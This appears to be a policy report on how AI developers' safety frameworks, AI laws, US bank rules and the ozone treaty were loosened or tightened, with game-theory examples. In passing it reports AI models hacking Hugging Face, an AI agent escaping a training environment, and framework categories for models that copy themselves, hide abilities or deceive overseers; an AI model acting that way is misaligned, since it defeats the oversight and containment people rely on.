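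## Company safety policies that the company itself can change

A developer can relax its own safety policy without persuading a legislature, because it both makes the rule and bears the cost of following it. This removes the bargaining in the worked example. The company relaxes its policy whenever the saving is larger than the revision cost plus the value it places on the safety it gives up. The procedure is short, so most of the revision cost is damage to the company's reputation, which depends on how staff, customers and officials judge a company that breaks a commitment.

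### What a safety framework promises

In 2023 METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a developer will apply if its models develop dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

Anthropic, for example, publicly committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. One of the policy's thresholds concerned models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to apply a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include software that screens users' requests and the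 model's answers, and security measures to stop anyone stealing the model's weights.

A company gives up little when it makes such a promise, since no model has reached the threshold yet. The sacrifice comes later, when the company has a finished or nearly finished product that it wants to sell.

The company also decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and the tests often leave room for argument. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. In unclear cases the company applied the safeguards as a precaution. A less careful developer could have concluded from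 the same results that its model was below the threshold, without changing its policy.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic publishes a dated log of revisions to its safety policy, which had reached at least its ninth version by July 2026. Three revisions loosened the policy in ways relevant to this report.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Tests every six months instead of every three | Systematic tracking of gaps in testing |
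| May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing of substance |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Some required safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases |

The 2024 rewrite followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken its own rules in small ways. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests, and it doubled the interval between rounds to avoid rushing them. That reason is sensible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself, but an outside regulator might have asked it to start earlier instead. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the two texts, points out that the old policy aimed at "containment", while the new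 one dealt only with security. Containment means stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's control as well as stopping thieves from taking it. Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to any model until the following May, so the rewrite doesn't seem to have rescued a particular product.

The May 2025 revision narrowed Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model the standard applied to. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the change minor, and few companies could be confident of stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model.

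Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was the largest retreat. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding measures for more capable models are in the second group. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the strongest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

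Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. The rewrite therefore came as its models were approaching a threshold, though it probably spared Anthropic little work. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, and it had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6.

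Anthropic had built the ASL-3 safeguards and found their cost reasonable, and it continued to improve them. It gave up promises about later levels, which it had mostly not defined or paid for. This fits the argument about money already spent.

Small revisions can also matter. In version 3.0, one threshold was AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress. Version 3.1 specified the overall rate. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the policy, but progress also depends on computing power, so a model could double researchers' output without reaching the threshold. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

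### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework as a beta in 2023 and assigned a dedicated team to maintain it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that the second version came out in April 2025, right before the model o3. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI added categories for models that could replicate themselves or hide their abilities, and stopped evaluating how persuasive its models were. Its recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion.

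Under the old framework, OpenAI could not release a model rated above medium, so a higher rating would have blocked a product. There is no public evidence that o3 would have received one, but after OpenAI removed the category, it no longer had to check. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle the danger by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service, and by watching for violations.

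OpenAI also said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk. This was less of a change than it sounds, because the old limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

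OpenAI began the next revision of its framework under different pressure. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, the company found that a new model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to one stage of training for models the company planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold and extended monitoring to more of its research. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

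OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. On 1 September it rated Astra as Critical under the 2025 version, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Starting a rewrite just as a model reaches the top threshold looks less suspicious here than it normally would, because OpenAI rated the model before replacing the rule and the changes it had already made were burdensome.

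Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind (2024) covered autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and machine-learning research, and Google DeepMind (2025) added the risk that a model might deliberately deceive the people overseeing it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version that September. Its additions included harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the category that OpenAI had dropped five months before.

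Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the new version raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-funded attackers. The analysis also criticised the framework's thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgement. None of these revisions is known to have exempted a Google model from a threshold it had already reached.

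On both persuasion and insiders, one developer relaxed its policy and another tightened its own within a year. The developers were building similar models and could read the same research, so better evidence can't fully explain either change.

### When a rival releases first

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. Fortune reported that, under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called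 "Commitments Related to Competitors", which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains.

The usual argument for letting a company relax its safeguards when another company has released a dangerous model without them is that anyone who wants to misuse AI can use that model, so the first company's safeguards protect fewer people. This argument is reasonable for misuse but weaker for models that escape human control, because each badly controlled model adds its own danger.

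These clauses also change what companies expect of each other. Suppose two companies have each promised to apply a safeguard. Dropping it saves a company 3. If only one company drops it, that company also takes sales worth 4 from the other. Each company that drops the safeguard raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, a loss of 2 for each of the two companies. A company that breaks its promise loses 6 in reputation, but only 2 if its rival has broken its promise too, because the clause then provides an excuse. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with both keeping their promises.

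| | B keeps its safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguard | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B −1 |
| A drops it | A −1, B −6 | A −3, B −3 |

If company A is sure that B will keep its safeguard, A keeps its own, because it would lose 1 by dropping it. But if A expects B to drop its safeguard, A loses 6 by keeping its own and only 3 by dropping it. B reasons in the same way, so both companies can end up breaking promises they wanted to keep, which leaves both worse off. A does better by dropping its safeguard as soon as it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that B will.

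Without the clause, breaking the promise would cost 6 in every case. If B dropped its safeguard, A would lose 7 by doing the same and 6 by keeping its own, so A would keep its promise whatever it expected B to do. But if the sales at stake rose from 4 to 6, a company would gain 1 by dropping its safeguard alone, and both promises would fail with or without the clause.

### Correcting mistakes or avoiding costs

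Developers defend their revisions by pointing out how little they knew when they wrote the first versions. In September 2023, Anthropic's models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The company had left its higher safety levels undefined until it knew more. It had also hoped that governments would act by the time its models were dangerous enough to need those levels. When they didn't, Anthropic could have defined the levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it admitted that it couldn't meet the higher levels alone.

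GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research institute, broadly accepts this. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also values the new risk reports, though they still depend mostly on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI's main fear is that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, much as in the example above.

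Not knowing enough when it wrote the policy is a good reason for a company to change a test or a threshold, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, which it made for exactly the situation where a dangerous model was ready and the safeguards were not. Anthropic could also foresee in 2023 that it would have competitors. The new duties in version 3.0 mostly require it to publish information, while the ones it gave up could have delayed a product. Anthropic argues that public goals, which it will grade itself on, will still push its staff to work faster on safety. If so, the policy may do more good than a strict promise the company would have broken, but the public has lost a clear way to check whether Anthropic has kept its word.

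Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers the company has named and can measure. A developer that admits how little it knows has reason to prepare for other dangers too.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 turned part of this voluntary system into law. Large developers must follow their frameworks and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. This makes it risky for them to ignore a strict policy or weaken it quietly. But the state doesn't have to approve the change or the reasons for it, so a company whose new model fails its framework can lawfully rewrite the framework instead of holding the model back. Because the 30 days start when the framework changes, the company might even release the model before the public sees the new rules.

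Publishing a safety framework also affects what rivals expect. A company that suspects a competitor of cutting safeguards can check the competitor's framework, so a false rumour is less likely to make both companies weaken their own safeguards. But the company will also learn quickly if the competitor does relax its framework, and may follow.

Developers have some choice over which of their promises the law covers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal practices, including those that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, a company can probably weaken its more ambitious voluntary policy without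 having to justify the change under SB 53.

The law can still require a company to address a risk that it has dropped from its own policy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework, but a year later its *Frontier Governance Framework* included a section on harmful manipulation. The EU code requires signatories to assess that risk, and OpenAI couldn't remove it from the EU's list by itself.

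### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a starting point for shared safety standards. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that careful companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped a training environment, and said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

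OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure. It scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with lower scores meaning better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores the week before. He accepted that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Unlike the computing thresholds in current laws, perplexity also picks up improvements that let developers train a better model with the same computing power.

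Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

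Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but prefer other ways of slowing development. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models whose weights anyone can download improved about 52% as fast at constant perplexity as the best such models did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behaved similarly, which Ivanov thinks is uncertain, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. A limit that nobody revised would therefore allow more capable models every year.

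Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, who could revise it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt the limits individually, and each would commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. If each company also judges when it has reached the milestone, the limit is another safety framework, with the same weakness. The plan resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, but it has no independent regulator to adjust the limit.

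Companies could instead agree that a limit changes only when all of them consent. That would make the limit harder to loosen, and a company that had fallen behind would have a reason to refuse in order to hold back the leader. The leader could respond by leaving the agreement. The companies would also need a common set of text for measuring perplexity, and whoever chose that text could make the limit stricter or looser without changing its numerical value.

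If governments set the limits, developers couldn't raise them on their own, though they could lobby for it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for national and international standards, with the United States taking the lead. American limits alone would leave Chinese developers free to catch up, and a strong Chinese model could then become the reason to relax those limits, as a rival's release does under some company frameworks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected a pause in an essay on slowing frontier development published on 30 November, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require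 an international agreement.

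## Bank rules and the ozone treaty: two older cases with known outcomes

The AI revisions described so far are too recent to judge by their results. The EU's postponed duties have not begun, Colorado's new law starts in January 2027, and the companies rewrote most of their safety policies within the past two years. American bank rules and the treaty that protects the ozone layer have longer histories. Congress relaxed the bank rules eight years after adopting them, and a bank that benefited from the change failed five years later. Governments tightened the ozone treaty twice in its first five years, and much of the industry it restricted came to accept the changes.

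### How mid-sized banks left the stricter regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to meet tougher requirements on capital and liquid assets, undergo stress tests that estimated their losses in a hypothetical crisis, and plan how to wind down in an orderly way if they failed.

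Mid-sized banks complained, with some justification, that the Fed had designed the standards with the largest banks in mind. Arnold & Porter's *Senate Passes Bill Modifying the Dodd-Frank Act and Providing Other Regulatory Relief* (2018) explains that the Fed applied essentially the same requirements to every group above $50 billion, with some extra ones above $250 billion. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise the threshold, arguing that his bank's business carried little risk. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also thought the threshold was too low. He sat on the board of Signature Bank, which would fail two days after SVB.

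Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018. The change needed the consent of both chambers and the president, and enough Democrats agreed for it to pass the Senate 67 to 31. The law freed banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion from almost all the stricter standards and left the Fed to decide for those between $100 billion and $250 billion. It also helped small lenders. *The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief & Consumer Protection Act*, a summary from the office of Senator Warner, a Democratic supporter, opens with family mortgages. Opponents said the bill would weaken important protections for the benefit of large, profitable banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018).

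The Fed used this discretion sparingly. In July 2018 it raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, and in 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories, with the mildest rules for the one SVB would later join. SVB had only just reached the old threshold. On 2 July 2018 it received extra time to meet some of the old requirements, and four days later the Fed's response to the new law made the extension unnecessary. SVB had run its own stress test every year since 2014, but after 2018 it no longer had to. Because most of the cost recurs each year, the money SVB had already spent gave it little reason to defend the requirement.

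### What the relaxation contributed to SVB's failure

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the government's insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

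The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure seven weeks later. Its staff compared SVB's accounts with the rules that would have applied without the 2018 law and the regulations that followed it.

| Requirement under the old rules | How SVB would have done |
|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Failed, with 91% of the required amount in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
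| Enough stable funding for a year | Passed |
| Capital that reflects losses on bonds available for sale | Capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1%, still above the ordinary minimum |
| Capital of at least 3% of total exposures | Passed |
| Annual stress test by the Fed | First test in 2020 instead of 2024; result unknown |

The liquidity rule is the strongest evidence that the relaxation mattered. To meet it in February 2023, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets. That would not have covered the first day's withdrawals, but the bank would also have had to publish its ratio every quarter, and a shortfall might have forced it to change course months earlier. The evidence on capital is weaker. SVB's largest losses were on bonds it had classed as held to maturity, and neither version of the rules counted those losses. A stress test might have missed the danger too. The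 Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall.

The liquidity and capital rules that would have covered SVB had separate thresholds from the $50 billion one that Congress raised. According to the Federal Reserve, they applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB passed the second figure in 2020, but regulators had removed that trigger in 2019. The most important concession to SVB may therefore have been the regulators' rule change, which got far less public attention than the act of Congress. This assumes that SVB would have grown in the same way under the old rules, but it might have kept its foreign exposure under $10 billion to avoid them.

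Supervision also weakened, partly without any change in the rules. The Federal Reserve found that the higher threshold delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they told SVB to expect an informal enforcement action over its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

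### The case that management and supervisors were to blame

The Fed's review of SVB's collapse put the bank's managers first among the causes. They removed protection against rising interest rates, and when the bank broke its internal risk limits, they changed the assumptions in its models. McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* reports on later interviews with 16 employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. One of them thought SVB's risk teams lacked the talent and expertise they needed.

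Supervisors also failed to use the powers they still had. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed a liquidity test that did apply to it. These failures broke a Fed regulation and should have led to an order to fix the problem immediately, but supervisors treated them as an operational matter. Fortune (2023) reported that separate federal reviews also criticised regulators' lack of urgency.

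*A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, accepts these two causes but lists inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises third, where the Fed's review had listed the relaxation. The Fed's inspector general took a position between the two. According to Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), the inspector general blamed the relaxation only for supervisors' failings during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

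In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of a new review by the consulting firm Starling. She said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that the 2019 relaxation of bank rules had not caused their delays. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. The Fed did not release the full report at the time. Critics had already objected, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the relaxation, and that Bowman had voted for it.

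Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different years. Bowman's finding concerns 2022, when SVB was already above $100 billion and under closer supervision. It doesn't show what supervisors would have found had that supervision started three years earlier, or whether the missing liquidity rule mattered. In its 2023 review, the Fed acknowledged that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but said they would probably have made it more resilient (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). One failure can't support a much stronger conclusion. The relaxation removed some protection from a badly run bank, and supervisors who were slow to enforce the weaker rules might have been slow to enforce the stricter ones too.

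### A treaty that governments could tighten without ratifying it again

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The original *Montreal Protocol* required developed countries to cut production and consumption of the main CFCs to half their 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s.

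Members of the *Montreal Protocol* can change it in two ways. An amendment can add new chemicals or institutions, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the limits or dates for chemicals already covered, and it binds every member. Members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and they must base the decision on regular assessments of the science, technology and economics. They must seek consensus first and can use a two-thirds vote only as a last resort.

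At first, the countries in that two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption, which gave the biggest users great weight. The 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, instead required a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others can outvote it. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A government that dislikes the result can only comply, break the treaty or leave it.

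The table shows the limits for developed countries, with small exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had about ten more years.

| Meeting | Main CFCs | Halons (used in fire extinguishers) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels from mid-1998 | No increase from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | None from 1994 |

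The Copenhagen meeting also shows how much time the simpler procedure saves. Its adjustments bound all members from September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment adopted at the same meeting, which covered additional chemicals, came into force in June 1994, and only for countries that had ratified it. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further adjustments in 1995, 1997 and later years.

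Countries have phased out almost all production of the chemicals the ozone treaty originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

### Why chemical producers accepted tighter limits

The easy procedure for changing the treaty doesn't explain why the changes made it stricter. The 1987 text let a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of consumption cancel the 50% cut. If the main producing countries had wanted to protect their CFC plants, they could have tried to use that provision.

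New science was one reason they didn't. By 1988, researchers had strong evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica and that ozone was also being lost elsewhere. The producers' interests had also changed. DuPont, the largest, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation began to look less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, since they would cost more than CFCs. In March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

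This can turn an opponent of a rule into a defender, as a hypothetical producer that earns 5 from CFCs shows. A plant for making substitutes would cost 6 and bring in 10 if governments ban CFCs, but only 3 if customers can still buy the cheaper product. Before building the plant, the producer prefers no ban, because it would earn 5 without one and 4 (10 minus 6) with one. Once the plant is built, the producer earns 10 under the ban and 8 (5 plus 3) if governments lift it, so it will defend the ban. In the AI example, money already spent on compliance reduced the developer's saving from a relaxation from 11 to 4, but the developer still gained. Here the producer would lose 2, because its investment gave it something to sell.

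The same motive can later delay a rule. Some early substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also damaged the ozone layer, though much less. Companies that had invested in them had reason to want a slow phase-out, and the 1992 amendment gave developed countries until 2030 to complete it.

### Which reforms last after enactment

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied this problem in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows six American reforms after they became law. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes them as made for the general public, without the support of powerful interest groups and often against their wishes. The reforms that lasted had changed institutions or the interests and investments of the groups they affected.

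Airline deregulation is the clearest success. After Congress opened the market in 1978, new airlines entered and old ones rebuilt their route networks. Congress also abolished the agency that had set fares, so airlines had no obvious place to ask for the old protection. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it created few new groups that would lose if the breaks came back, and Congress restored many of them.

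In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that durable policies encourage consumers or firms to make hard-to-reverse investments, and tend to divide their opponents. Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold did neither. It gave mid-sized banks a shared complaint, while the depositors and taxpayers it protected had made no investments because of it and mostly didn't know it existed. The ozone treaty divided CFC producers from the companies that used CFCs and made the largest producers competitors in a new market.

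A policy can also last because it gives an organised group something to lose. Patashnik and Zelizer describe Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, which President Lyndon Johnson expected its beneficiaries to defend. Some of its sponsors had hoped this support would lead Congress to extend the programme to other groups, but it did not, so a reform can be politically secure without growing.

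Patashnik chose reforms that were especially vulnerable to attack, and six cases can't establish how often reforms fail. Policies in general may last much longer. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a summary of a later statistical study, puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years, with a lower risk of repeal after the first few decades. But counting the years until repeal can miss the revisions that matter here, which weaken a law without repealing it. Dodd-Frank is still law, but a bank four times the size of the law's original threshold was exempt from many of its requirements.

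### What carries over to AI

AI has no close equivalent of the substitute chemicals. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, so producers could obey the ban and still sell to the same customers. A developer told to hold back its most capable model has nothing comparable to offer instead. Rules on safeguards are closer to the ozone case, since a company that has built strong security or monitoring can sell it to others, or gain when the law makes its competitors pay for the same thing. Mandatory audits would also create a new industry with an interest in keeping them. But auditors are likely to have less money than developers and would be separate from them, whereas DuPont made both the banned chemicals and the substitutes.

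Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in having few producers, which makes it easier to identify whom a rule must bind. CFC producers couldn't gain much by moving outside the treaty, because its members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-member countries. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign developers that sell in the EU. A serious difference is that anyone can download a model whose weights are public, while a new CFC plant takes money and equipment.

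Governments could count CFCs in tonnes and check the totals against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than it should have, and they later traced much of the excess gas to eastern China. A bank's risk is harder to measure. SVB could make its own liquidity test easier to pass by changing the assumptions, which would have been harder under a standard formula with published results. AI rules have no measure as good as CFC tonnage or a standard liquidity formula. Computing power can be counted but is a poor guide to danger, and a developer that runs its own capability tests has some of the freedom SVB had to change the assumptions.

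AI differs least favourably from these two cases in its speed of change. An adjustment to the ozone treaty takes about a year from proposal to effect, which was fast enough for chemical plants. SVB tripled in size in two years, but under the rules its first stress test by the Fed was not due until 2024. AI models can change substantially within months, so a threshold that adjusts automatically, or that a regulator can move, would have to work faster than the ozone treaty or the bank rules. The ozone negotiators also had a fixed end point. A tonne of CFCs did as much damage in 1996 as in 1987, and once the limit reached zero, nobody had to tighten it again. A limit on AI capability has no such end point, so developers can ask for a higher limit with each new generation of models.

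## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the 14 cases below, seven ended with looser rules, two with stricter rules and two with a mixture. In the other three, the rules held. SB 1047 never became law, but its veto shaped the Californian law that followed.

| Case | Who could revise it (consents) | Did duties already apply? | Who pressed for change | Who defended the rule | What changed | Result |
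|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Parliament and Council (2) | No | Companies, several governments | Consumer and digital rights groups | Start postponed by 12 to 16 months | Looser |
| EU general-purpose model duties | Parliament and Council (2) | No, but a month away | Companies | The Commission | Nothing of substance | Held |
| EU staff literacy duty | Parliament and Council (2) | Yes | The Commission, telecoms companies | Consumer groups, data protection bodies | Duty softened | Looser |
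| Colorado's 2024 law | Two chambers and governor (3) | No | Companies, investors, the governor | Labour and consumer groups | Delayed, then replaced | Looser |
| California's SB 1047 | Governor, by veto (1) | Never law | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Safety groups, some AI researchers | Vetoed; a lighter bill followed | Looser |
| California's SB 53, since adoption | Two chambers and governor (3) | Yes | OpenAI, to strengthen it | No known attempt to weaken it in the state | Nothing yet | Held |
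| New York's RAISE Act | Two chambers and governor (3) | No | The governor, technology companies | The bill's sponsor | California's text replaced much of it | Looser |
| Biden's reporting order | President (1) | Yes | The new president | Nobody with a vote | Revoked | Looser |
| State AI laws, against federal override | Congress and president (3, usually with 60 senators) | Some | White House, some developers | State officials of both parties | No override passed | Held |
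| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | The company (1) | Mostly not | The company | Outside critics | Some safeguards became recommendations; reports added | Mixed |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | The company (1) | Yes | The company | Outside critics | Persuasion dropped; other dangers added | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The company (1) | In part | The company | Not contested | More dangers covered, stronger security | Stricter |
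| US bank rules, 2018 | Congress and president (3); the Fed for some rules (1) | Yes | Mid-sized banks | Opponents in Congress | Thresholds raised | Looser |
| Ozone treaty, 1990 and 1992 | Member governments (consensus or two-thirds) | Not the main cuts | Governments, citing new science | Makers of substitutes | Half cut became a phase-out | Stricter |

### Whether rules fall before they apply

The worked example predicts that a rule is weakest before it applies, when companies have not yet spent the money that a relaxation could save. Of the six adopted rules that clearly became looser, three did so before they applied: the EU's high-risk duties, Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act. The other three already applied when they became looser. The bank rules had applied for years, Biden's order for over a year, and the EU's literacy duty since February 2025. The general-purpose duties don't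 fit the prediction either, because companies asked for a delay just before the duties began to apply and didn't get one.

The type of cost explains these exceptions better than the date does. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the EU's revision did not suspend or defer duties that already applied, though it did soften the literacy duty. According to a March 2026 European Parliament briefing, the Commission expected that ending companies' literacy duty would save businesses about €223 million a year, more than the €68 million to €204 million from delaying the high-risk duties. The actual saving will be smaller because the final law kept a weaker literacy duty. Training costs recur, like those of the banks' stress tests, so companies' past compliance did little to protect the duty.

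### Whether fewer consents make a rule easier to loosen

Trump ended Biden's order on his own on his first day back in office, while the ten-year ban on state AI laws needed Congress and failed in the Senate. Within the EU case, the Commission was flexible about the code of practice for general-purpose models, which it could adjust alone, but not about the legal deadline, which it couldn't change alone.

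The other cases fit less well. Colorado's law and the bank rules each needed three consents to change, yet both became looser. Google DeepMind needs only its own consent and has mostly made its policy stricter. Requiring several consents protects a rule only if at least one of the bodies wants to keep it. In the EU, the two parliamentary committees in charge backed their version of the revision by 101 votes to 9, and in Colorado only one senator voted against the replacement. The number of consents seems to affect how quickly a rule changes more than whether it becomes looser or stricter. Biden's order was revoked in a day, the EU's revision took eight months, and Colorado's replacement came almost two years after officials first promised changes.

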